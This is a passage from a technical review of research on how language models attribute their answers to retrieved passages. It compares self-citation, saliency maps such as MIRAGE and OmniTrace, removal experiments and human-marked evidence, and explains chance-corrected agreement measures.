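The reward can handle repeated facts if the model proposes citing every copy. In the earlier example, where two passages both name a capital, citing both gives a reward of log(0.95 / 0.20) = 1.56, while citing only A gives log(0.93 / 0.94) = −0.01.

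For each statement, the model writes ten possible citations and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. The researchers then train the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. The selected citations tend to be longer, so a model could learn simply to cite more. The researchers therefore pad the shorter originals with random nearby sentences. Without the padding, citation precision on HotpotQA was 62.9% instead of 82.3%.

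Chuang and colleagues began with LongCite-8B, a model already trained to cite sentences, and tested it on long documents. Its citation F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 73.8 to 77.9 with training, and to 79.1 when the trained model also chose among ten candidates. They claim that the method teaches contributive attribution, in which the model cites what led to its statement. The reward makes that plausible, but the F1 scores can't confirm it because they measure only whether the cited sentences support each statement, as judged by GPT-4o.

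Trinh and colleagues object that stored knowledge makes such a reward misleading. In the earlier example of a bridge's opening year, the reward for citing the passage is 3.84 if the model has not already stored the year, but only 0.03 if it has.

The objection is weaker than it appears from those numbers, because SelfCite compares citations only for the same statement. If the model knows the year, citing an irrelevant passage gets a reward of about −0.03, so the right passage still scores higher. But margins this small may reflect accidents of wording. Trinh and colleagues found that rankings changed once a model had learned the facts, but they did not train a model with this reward, so nobody knows how often such a model would select the wrong passage.

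The reward also cannot train a model to leave out a citation. In this example, citing nothing earns −0.03 as well, so citing the passage earns a higher reward even if the model answered from memory.

Abbas and colleagues used the claims from their substitution experiment to test whether the drop and the hold could identify answers that came from memory. The average AUC across six models was 0.594 for the drop and 0.674 for the hold, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They suggest that removing a passage withdraws support from every possible answer at once, so it doesn't force a choice between the passage's value and the remembered one.

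Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages gave a higher AUC, 0.79. But this mostly detected whether the model could produce the number without the passages. Among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could make without them, the AUC fell to 0.65.

### Asking the model or running it again

Anyone who controls the prompt can skip the model's report and rerun the model without the information. Zhou and colleagues found that one extra answer reproduced their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is optimistic because that answer was one of the four behind each label. In defense of CREDIT, they argue that rerunning requires an extra run for every answer and every piece of information, and that a user who receives a single response can't do it.

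Models are also poor at predicting how missing information would change their answers. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, asked ten models that read text and images to predict their answer if a missing input were restored, and then restored it. Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. When the models listed a film's genres from only its plot summary or its poster, adding the other changed the answer for a median of 70.1% of films. The median predicted rate was at most 9.6% on any task. Even one added genre counted as a change, which probably raised the 70.1% figure. The prompt's wording also affected the predictions. For two of the models, removing a remark that repeating the current answer was acceptable raised the median predicted rate for films from 10.3% to 32.0%.

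Reruns without a passage and models' reports of what changed their answers share a limit, because both concern whether the answer depends on the passage. Zhou and colleagues state that "non-influential" means no measured change in the answer, "not the absence of internal reliance". One of their examples shows the difference. A model wrote in its reasoning that it did not recognise the phrase "Quality Vandal" and would go with a search result. It gave the same answer in three of four runs without that result, so the study classed the result as non-influential and the model's credit to it as false.

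This creates a problem for the line that CREDIT trains the model to write. Under the prompt, the model should write "none" if it answered from its own knowledge alone, but the training label is "none" whenever the model would usually have given the same answer anyway. In Abbas and colleagues' substitution experiment, Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the edited passage even when it could have answered from memory. If it treats true passages the same way, CREDIT would train it to write "none" for many answers that it took from a passage.

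## Agreement studies: saliency maps, human-marked evidence and the model's own citations

Retrieved passages can be identified as important to a model's answer in three ways: the model cites them, a saliency map gives them the highest scores, or human annotators mark them as evidence. A map that agrees with the annotators has found passages that support the answer, while one that agrees with the citations has found the passages the model reported. To learn which passages the answer depended on, researchers have to hide passages from the model and check whether the answer changes.

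### Measuring agreement

Suppose a prompt contains five passages. A saliency map gives its two highest scores to passages 1 and 3, and the model cites passages 1 and 2. A common measure of overlap is F1, which is twice the number of shared passages divided by the total number of picks:

F1 = (2 × 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.5

This looks like moderate agreement, but random picks would often do as well. Of the ten possible pairs of passages, one matches the citations exactly, six share one passage with them and three share none. The average F1 for a random pair is therefore

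(1 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 0.4

If the map picks m of n passages and the model cites c, the F1 expected by chance is 2mc / [n(m + c)]. When the map picks two of fifteen passages and the model cites two, this is only 0.13, so an F1 of 0.5 would be much stronger evidence of agreement than where the chance level is higher.

Some studies instead count the passages on which two selections agree. In the example, both include passage 1 and both leave out 4 and 5, so they agree on 60% of the passages. Random pairs would agree on 52%. Cohen's kappa rescales the agreement so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1:

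κ = (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17

### Settling a disagreement

The map and the citations in the example disagree about passages 2 and 3. Hiding each passage in turn can help show whether the map or the citations fit the answer better. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.90 when all five passages are present.

| Probability without passage 3 | Probability without passage 2 | Likely explanation |
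|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.89 | The answer depended on passage 3. The map fits better, and the citation of passage 2 may be unfaithful. |
| 0.89 | 0.30 | The answer depended on passage 2. The citation fits better, and the map is poor. |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | The answer depended on both, and each account left one out. |
| 0.89 | 0.88 | The answer did not depend on either passage alone. |

The last case needs another run with both passages hidden. If the probability then falls to 0.25, the two passages are redundant, and the map may have highlighted one copy of a fact while the model cited the other. If it stays near 0.90, passage 1 or the model's stored knowledge was enough, although the model could still have used passage 2 or 3.

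The map and the citations may also disagree because a passage can influence an answer without supporting it. In the earlier example of a misread sentence about Bonn, a good map should highlight the sentence, but a model told to cite only supporting evidence should leave it out.

### MIRAGE and human annotators

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE, their gradient-based citation method, with human judgements in XOR-AttriQA, a dataset of short factual questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. An older model, mT5-base, had generated the answers, and people had judged whether each document supported them.

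MIRAGE needs the gradients from the run that produced the answer, but the dataset did not record the order of the documents. The researchers therefore shuffled the documents up to 200 times, until the model reproduced the original answer. This worked for 1,144 of the 4,720 test examples.

| Method | Average agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| MIRAGE, with a threshold tuned on 142 annotated examples | 86.7% |
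| Entailment model, after translation into English | 84.2% |
| MIRAGE, without tuning | 83.4% |
| Entailment model, without translation | 68.0% |

The entailment model, TRUE, has 11 billion parameters and judges whether one text implies another. Both MIRAGE figures come from keeping the top 5% of context tokens. Keeping the top three tokens instead lowered them to 84.8% and 79.0%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because Qi and colleagues do not report a chance level. On Bengali, the entailment model, run without translation, agreed with the annotators only 33.8% of the time. If this English-language model gave nearly every Bengali document the same label, always choosing the other label would have agreed with the annotators about 66% of the time. Some of MIRAGE's agreement could therefore come from one label being much more common than the other.

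The annotators judged whether a document supported an answer, and a checker can do that well without access to the model that produced the answer. In a second test on all 4,720 examples, the researchers forced mT5 to reproduce the annotated answers, using one document at a time. MIRAGE's first step alone reached 86.9% agreement with the annotators with tuning and 82.7% without. An entailment model fine-tuned on a million examples reached 92.2%, and a fine-tuned version of Google's PaLM 2 reached 94.1%. Neither checker used information about how mT5 produced its answers, so their higher agreement does not make them better guides to what it relied on.

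### MIRAGE and self-citation

Qi and colleagues also compared MIRAGE with models' own citations on ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum that call for long explanations. They had reason to doubt those citations because, they write, earlier studies found that models' explanations of their own answers looked plausible but generally did not match their internal reasoning.

Two models from 2023, Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr β 7B, answered from five documents and cited them. The researchers then removed the citations and used MIRAGE to attribute the same sentences to documents. They used TRUE to score each set of citations for recall (whether the cited documents together implied the sentence) and precision (whether each cited document was needed). They did not report how often the models' citations matched MIRAGE's.

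| Model | Source of the citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr β 7B | Model | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr β 7B | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Model | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE's advantage in recall probably comes from citations the models left out. Zephyr gave no citation for 54.5% of its sentences and Llama 2 gave none for 62.4%, and each of these sentences scored zero for recall. When either model did cite, its citations supported the sentence roughly 53% of the time (recall divided by the share of sentences with a citation), though the models may have cited mainly the sentences that were easiest to support.

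Scoring by support can also favour citations that have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared systems that cite while writing with systems that write first and add citations afterwards. Nearly all of them used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Citations added afterwards could not have recorded what produced the text, yet human evaluators found that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of those systems' outputs, compared with 69% for the systems that cited while writing. The systems differed in other ways too, so timing may not explain the gap.

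### Disagreements up close

Three of Qi and colleagues' examples from Zephyr show different reasons for disagreement. In the first, Zephyr left out a citation. Asked how a library book's bar code can set off an alarm, it repeated a document's explanation that each book has a security strip, which the library desensitizes when someone borrows the book. Both MIRAGE and TRUE traced this explanation to the document.

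In another answer to the same question, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms. It cited a document that says the code stops the siren once it has gone off. TRUE accepted the citation, but MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this in MIRAGE's favour, because the document does not support the claim. Yet the document does mention entering a code on a keypad, so Zephyr probably used it and got its meaning wrong. If so, the citation correctly identified a document the model had used, and MIRAGE missed it. Deleting the document would help to settle this, but Qi and colleagues do not report trying it.

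In the third example, about why airlines oversell flights, Zephyr attributed a claim to "Science ABC", a website named in the titles of two documents. Only one of the documents supports the claim, but MIRAGE cited both because the name in each title made the same name more likely in the answer. The saliency map may be accurate for the words "Science ABC", but it becomes misleading when MIRAGE turns it into a citation for the whole sentence.

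### Hiding what the model cited

Yan and colleagues tested citations by hiding the cited material, which gives more direct evidence of whether the model relied on it. They asked each model to answer again and cite its source after every sentence. They then hid the cited items and measured how much more this lowered the answer's probability than hiding random items did. They repeated the test with the same number of items chosen by OmniTrace, their attention-based method.

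On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the items OmniTrace chose had 1.7 times as much effect as hiding the items the model cited on documents, and 3.1 times as much on audio. On video the effects were about equal. These figures cover only responses with a valid citation, which the model gave in 82% of document responses, 38% of audio responses and 31% of video responses. Of the 120 audio responses that gave a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions, so those citations were clearly not reports of what the model had used.

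For MiniCPM-o 4.5, by contrast, hiding the text passages, images and video seconds the model cited had more effect than hiding those OmniTrace chose. OmniTrace did better only on audio, with a lift (the effect beyond that of hiding random items) of 0.098, compared with 0.064 for the citations. It also did better on audio for Qwen3-Omni-30B, a larger model, with a lift of 0.152 compared with 0.127.

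The document result for MiniCPM may reflect a poor map rather than unusually good citations, since OmniTrace's default formula did badly there. With trained head weights, OmniTrace had a higher lift than the citations (0.432 compared with 0.267), although the citation figure comes from a different set of responses.

Citations did better when Yan and colleagues tested each sentence separately. The table gives the results for documents. Specificity is how much more hiding an item affected its own sentence than the answer's other sentences.

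| Model | Method | Lift, whole answer | Lift, single sentence | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Self-citation | 0.184 | 0.349 | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | OmniTrace | 0.351 | 0.376 | 0.245 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Leave-one-out | 0.368 | 0.404 | 0.286 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Self-citation | 0.267 | 0.907 | 0.903 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | OmniTrace, trained | 0.432 | 0.706 | 0.507 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Leave-one-out | 0.451 | 0.736 | 0.545 |

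On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, self-citation came close to OmniTrace's effect on single sentences and had higher specificity. On MiniCPM, self-citation scored higher than even leave-one-out. These comparisons are rough, because the self-citation results come from a separate run and include only responses with citations.

The citation markers may also have inflated the scores. Hiding a passage can make its marker less likely, and Yan and colleagues do not mention excluding the markers. Any inflation would probably be greater in the sentence-level results, because markers make up a larger share of a sentence that contains one than of a whole answer.

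### Asking for citations changes the answer

Asking for citations can also make a model's answers less accurate. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on video questions fell from 72.3% to 55.3% when Yan and colleagues asked it for a time span after each sentence. MiniCPM-o 4.5's accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points on video and 5.6 on audio.

Qi and colleagues found smaller losses on text. With the citation prompt, the correctness score on ELI5 fell from 11.3 to 9.9 for Zephyr and from 13.0 to 11.8 for Llama 2. The answers also scored lower on an automatic measure of fluency.

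The same prompt made the answers easier to attribute. MIRAGE's F1 was 45.6 on the Zephyr answers written with the citation prompt and 34.1 on those written without it. For Llama 2, the scores were 27.6 and 20.6. Qi and colleagues suggest that the instruction to cite leads models to write sentences closer to the documents.

A model asked to cite may therefore rely on its passages more than it otherwise would. A fair comparison of a map with citations should use the same answer for both. These researchers did this by removing the citation markers and running MIRAGE on the remaining text, but their results still apply to answers written under the citation prompt. A developer who wants to know how a model uses passages when no one asks for citations needs a map or a removal experiment, since only these can be applied to an answer written without that prompt.

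### Agreement with human-marked evidence

Yan and colleagues also checked how well each method matched evidence that people had marked. Each document question came with 15 items, about three of them marked. In the video test, people had marked the relevant time spans. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a marked item above an unmarked one.

| Method | Documents, AUC | Documents, top item marked | Video, AUC | Video, top second marked |
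|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.500 | 19.4% | 0.500 | 21.5% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.763 | 52.7% | 0.604 | 28.8% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.721 | 65.7% | 0.549 | 30.9% |
| ContextCite | 0.743 | 64.2% | 0.566 | 34.2% |
| OmniTrace | 0.829 | 69.8% | 0.637 | 23.0% |

The two removal methods generally had the largest effects in the hiding tests, but the lowest AUCs here apart from random ranking. Ranking by similarity of meaning had higher AUCs, even though it doesn't use the answering model. Repeated facts may partly explain the removal methods' low AUCs, because a reader would mark every copy of a fact, while leave-one-out can miss them all.

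The results also depend on the measure. The AUC reflects the whole ranking, including passages whose removal effects are too small to order reliably. The removal methods do better when only the top-ranked item counts. On video they beat OmniTrace by this measure, because OmniTrace tended to find the right part of the clip without giving a marked second the top rank.

OmniTrace's bias towards longer items explains little of its advantage on documents. People also tended to mark longer documents (rank correlation 0.25), so the bias could have helped, but the version with trained head weights had almost no such bias and still had an AUC of 0.815.

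On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the human-marked items had less effect than hiding OmniTrace's top items, with a lift of 0.211 compared with 0.348. On MiniCPM-o 4.5, hiding the human-marked items had about three times as much effect as hiding OmniTrace's. Whether human marks or a map better show what a model relied on can therefore depend on the model.

The models' own citations matched the human marks less well than OmniTrace's source labels did. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's documents, the F1 was 0.22 for the citations and 0.48 for OmniTrace's labels. Two random sets of three items out of 15 would have an average F1 of 0.20, though the chance level is lower if the model cited fewer than three. On Qwen3-Omni-30B, the scores were 0.39 and 0.61. But hiding the items that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B cited clearly affected its answers, so poor agreement with annotators does not show that those citations were unfaithful.

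### Correct answers with incomplete citations

In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) study citation failure, in which the answer is valid but the model does not cite all the evidence a reader needs to verify it. They separate this from cases where the answer is wrong, because a wrong answer may have no good evidence to cite. In their example, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If the model gives the right date but cites only the second document, its citations are incomplete.

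The study covered 18 models and four datasets. Each question came with about 20 documents, and the ones needed to answer it were known. The main measure is the share of these required documents that a model cites when it answers correctly. When a single document was enough, models with at least three billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. On MuSiQue, where an answer needs two to four documents, the share was 87.0% for GPT-5.2, 76.1% for Qwen3-32B and 54.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

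Unlike the 2023 models on ELI5, most of these models almost always cited something. On MuSiQue they usually cited too few documents. GPT-5.2 gave incomplete citations for 504 of its roughly 1,660 correct answers. In those cases it cited one document too few on average, but 89% of the documents it cited were correct.

Models were most likely to cite the document that contained the answer, and often omitted documents that supplied earlier steps. These omissions make the answer harder to check, but they don't necessarily mean that the citations misrepresent what the model used. If a model learned during training that Kinshasa is the capital, it may have answered without using the document that contains this fact. Buchmann and Gurevych still require a citation in this case, because they measure whether the cited documents support the answer.

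They tested whether stored knowledge affected citations by comparing questions that models could answer without any documents with questions they could not. On MuSiQue, the citations were more complete when the model already knew the answer, the opposite of what they had expected. But the comparison was based on whether the model knew the final answer, so it does not show whether a model omits a document from its citations when it knows only an earlier step.

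*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds a larger gap when models must cite an exact region of a PDF. It tested 20 models that read text and images. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and Qwen3.6-Plus had almost the same answer scores, 86.1 and 85.9 out of 100, but scored 76.0 and 17.5 when both the answer and the cited region had to be correct.

Some of the wrong citations may be location errors, where the model read the right table but wrote the wrong coordinates for it. Ma and colleagues also chose the reference evidence using a different, strong model. They masked one region at a time and kept each region whose removal made that model fail to answer. The tested model may have used other regions.

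### Citations drawn from attention

Buchmann and Gurevych also tested whether attention could replace a model's own citations. They scored each document by the attention it received from the answer's tokens, combining the attention heads in three ways. The first averaged all the heads. The second used only the heads that had given the highest scores to the correct documents on training questions. The third was AT2, which learns its head weights from removal experiments. The table shows the average percentage of required documents found on the four datasets.

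| Model | Model's citations | All heads | Selected heads | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.2 | 68.6 | 74.4 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7 | 78.0 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.9 | 61.4 | 84.8 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8 | 58.9 | 66.6 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.3 | 50.9 | 74.5 | 74.6 |

Selected heads and AT2 scored higher than the models' own citations on all three Llama models, but on none of the Qwen models. The measure favors the attention methods because it doesn't penalize extra documents, and these methods always returned one more document than the question required. The models' citations had no fixed number and often included too few documents.

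One dataset gives unusually good evidence about whether the attention maps were poor. It contains yes-or-no questions about passages in which the researchers had replaced real names with invented ones. Qwen3-32B answered 90% of these questions correctly with the documents and 41% without them, so most of its correct answers probably depended on the marked passage. The model cited that passage 99.9% of the time. Averaging attention over all heads found it only 15% of the time, compared with 10% for random picks. Here the disagreement between map and citation almost certainly means that the map was wrong. AT2 found the marked passage 79.6% of the time.

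An attention map contains little useful information when the answer is one word, because "yes" need not resemble anything in the passage and the model may have gathered the evidence at earlier tokens. Attention did better on longer answers. On questions about scientific papers and summaries of government reports, the selected attention heads beat all six models' citations by at least five percentage points. The score was the share of statements that a checking model judged supported by the top two passages.

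For all six models, a weighted sum of the citation and attention scores found more of the required evidence than the model's citations alone. Buchmann and Gurevych fitted the weights to known evidence, so the weighted sum is better at finding supporting documents but may not better show what the model used.

The Qwen models write out their reasoning before answering, and their attention maps identified more of the evidence when the researchers masked that reasoning. This fits the birth-year example, in which the final answer draws on a fact the model has already written down. But the resulting map shows how the model attends to the documents with the reasoning masked, and the reasoning was available when the model wrote its answer.
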